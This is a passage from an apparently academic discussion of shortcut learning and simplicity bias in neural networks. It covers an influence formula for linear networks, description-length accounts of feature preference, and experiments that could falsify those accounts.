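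*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* explains shortcuts without any cost for complexity. In a linear network trained on clusters of similar examples, the final influence of a cluster depends on its share of the data, π, the distance of its centre from zero, m, and the average spread of the clusters, σ²:

influence = π × m / (σ² + π × m²)

If m is 1 and σ² is 0.1, a cluster with 95% of the data has an influence of 0.90 and one with 5% has 0.33. If σ² is only 0.001, the values are 1.00 and 0.98, so the shortcut's advantage almost disappears. Adding more data of the same kind changes neither value, because influence depends on each cluster's share of the data, not on the total amount. A linear network that fits the training mix as well as possible can therefore still rely on a shortcut even with unlimited data. This is compatible with the second regime of Marty and colleagues, where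 the most predictive rule is not the robust one, but here the reason is the spread of the data rather than the complexity of a rule.

### Observations that would contradict the account

An account in which simplicity depends on the learner can explain almost any result after the fact. If a pretrained model keeps a shortcut, we can say the robust rule was complex for that model, and if it drops the shortcut, we can say the rule was simple for it. Under this account, even the useful biases that Mingard and colleagues distinguish from simplicity would count as a lower L.

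*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* notes that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or less, so not every rule can be simple for the same learner. This limit is weak, because 2⁵⁰⁰ is so large that pretraining could still shorten the description of any particular rule to 500 bits. The account is testable only if researchers measure L before they observe which rule the network uses, as Marty and colleagues did.

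Shah and colleagues' slab experiments would make a good test, because their networks kept using an imperfect linear feature although a slab rule seemed to give a shorter total description. The slab's description could be much longer when measured by learning speed than when written mathematically. If a network has to guess the first 5,000 labels before it starts to learn the slab, those labels take about 5,000 bits. The linear feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so it wastes about 0.1 bits per label. The network should then switch to the slab at around 50,000 examples, just above the 40,000 in the experiment. A researcher could measure how many bits the slab actually takes and train on several times the predicted number of examples. If the networks still ignored the slab, the formula would be wrong for this kind of data.

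The claim about pretraining needs a similar test, because Marty and colleagues raised it only in their discussion and started all their networks from random weights. Someone would have to measure the costs of a shortcut and a core feature at several stages of pretraining, predict the switching points, and fine-tune on datasets of different sizes. The claim would fail if pretraining cut the difference in cost to a fifth but the switching point stayed the same, or if the switching point moved while the costs stayed the same.

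Repeating this with several sizes of one model family would test whether the preference itself changes. Dividing the observed switching point by the predicted one estimates λ for each size. If λ stayed constant, that would support the idea that the preference stays the same and only the complexity of the hypotheses for the model changes. If λ rose with size, that would support Wilson, and if it fell, that would be consistent with the interpretation of Wurgaft and colleagues.

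The computation these measurements require is a serious obstacle. Prequential coding involves training a new network at each of many dataset sizes, so Marty and colleagues used simple pictures and networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* notes that researchers have applied existing measures of simplicity bias mostly to simple models, without validating them on large ones.

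Real tasks also have many partly predictive features that overlap, whereas Marty and colleagues compared rules that each used a separate feature. A classifier of bird photographs can combine evidence from the bird and the background, so it may not switch from one to the other at a single point. The experiment would then have to track how much weight the classifier gives each feature as the data grow. It is also unclear how to measure the complexity of a mixed rule, because learning one feature can reduce the complexity that the other adds.
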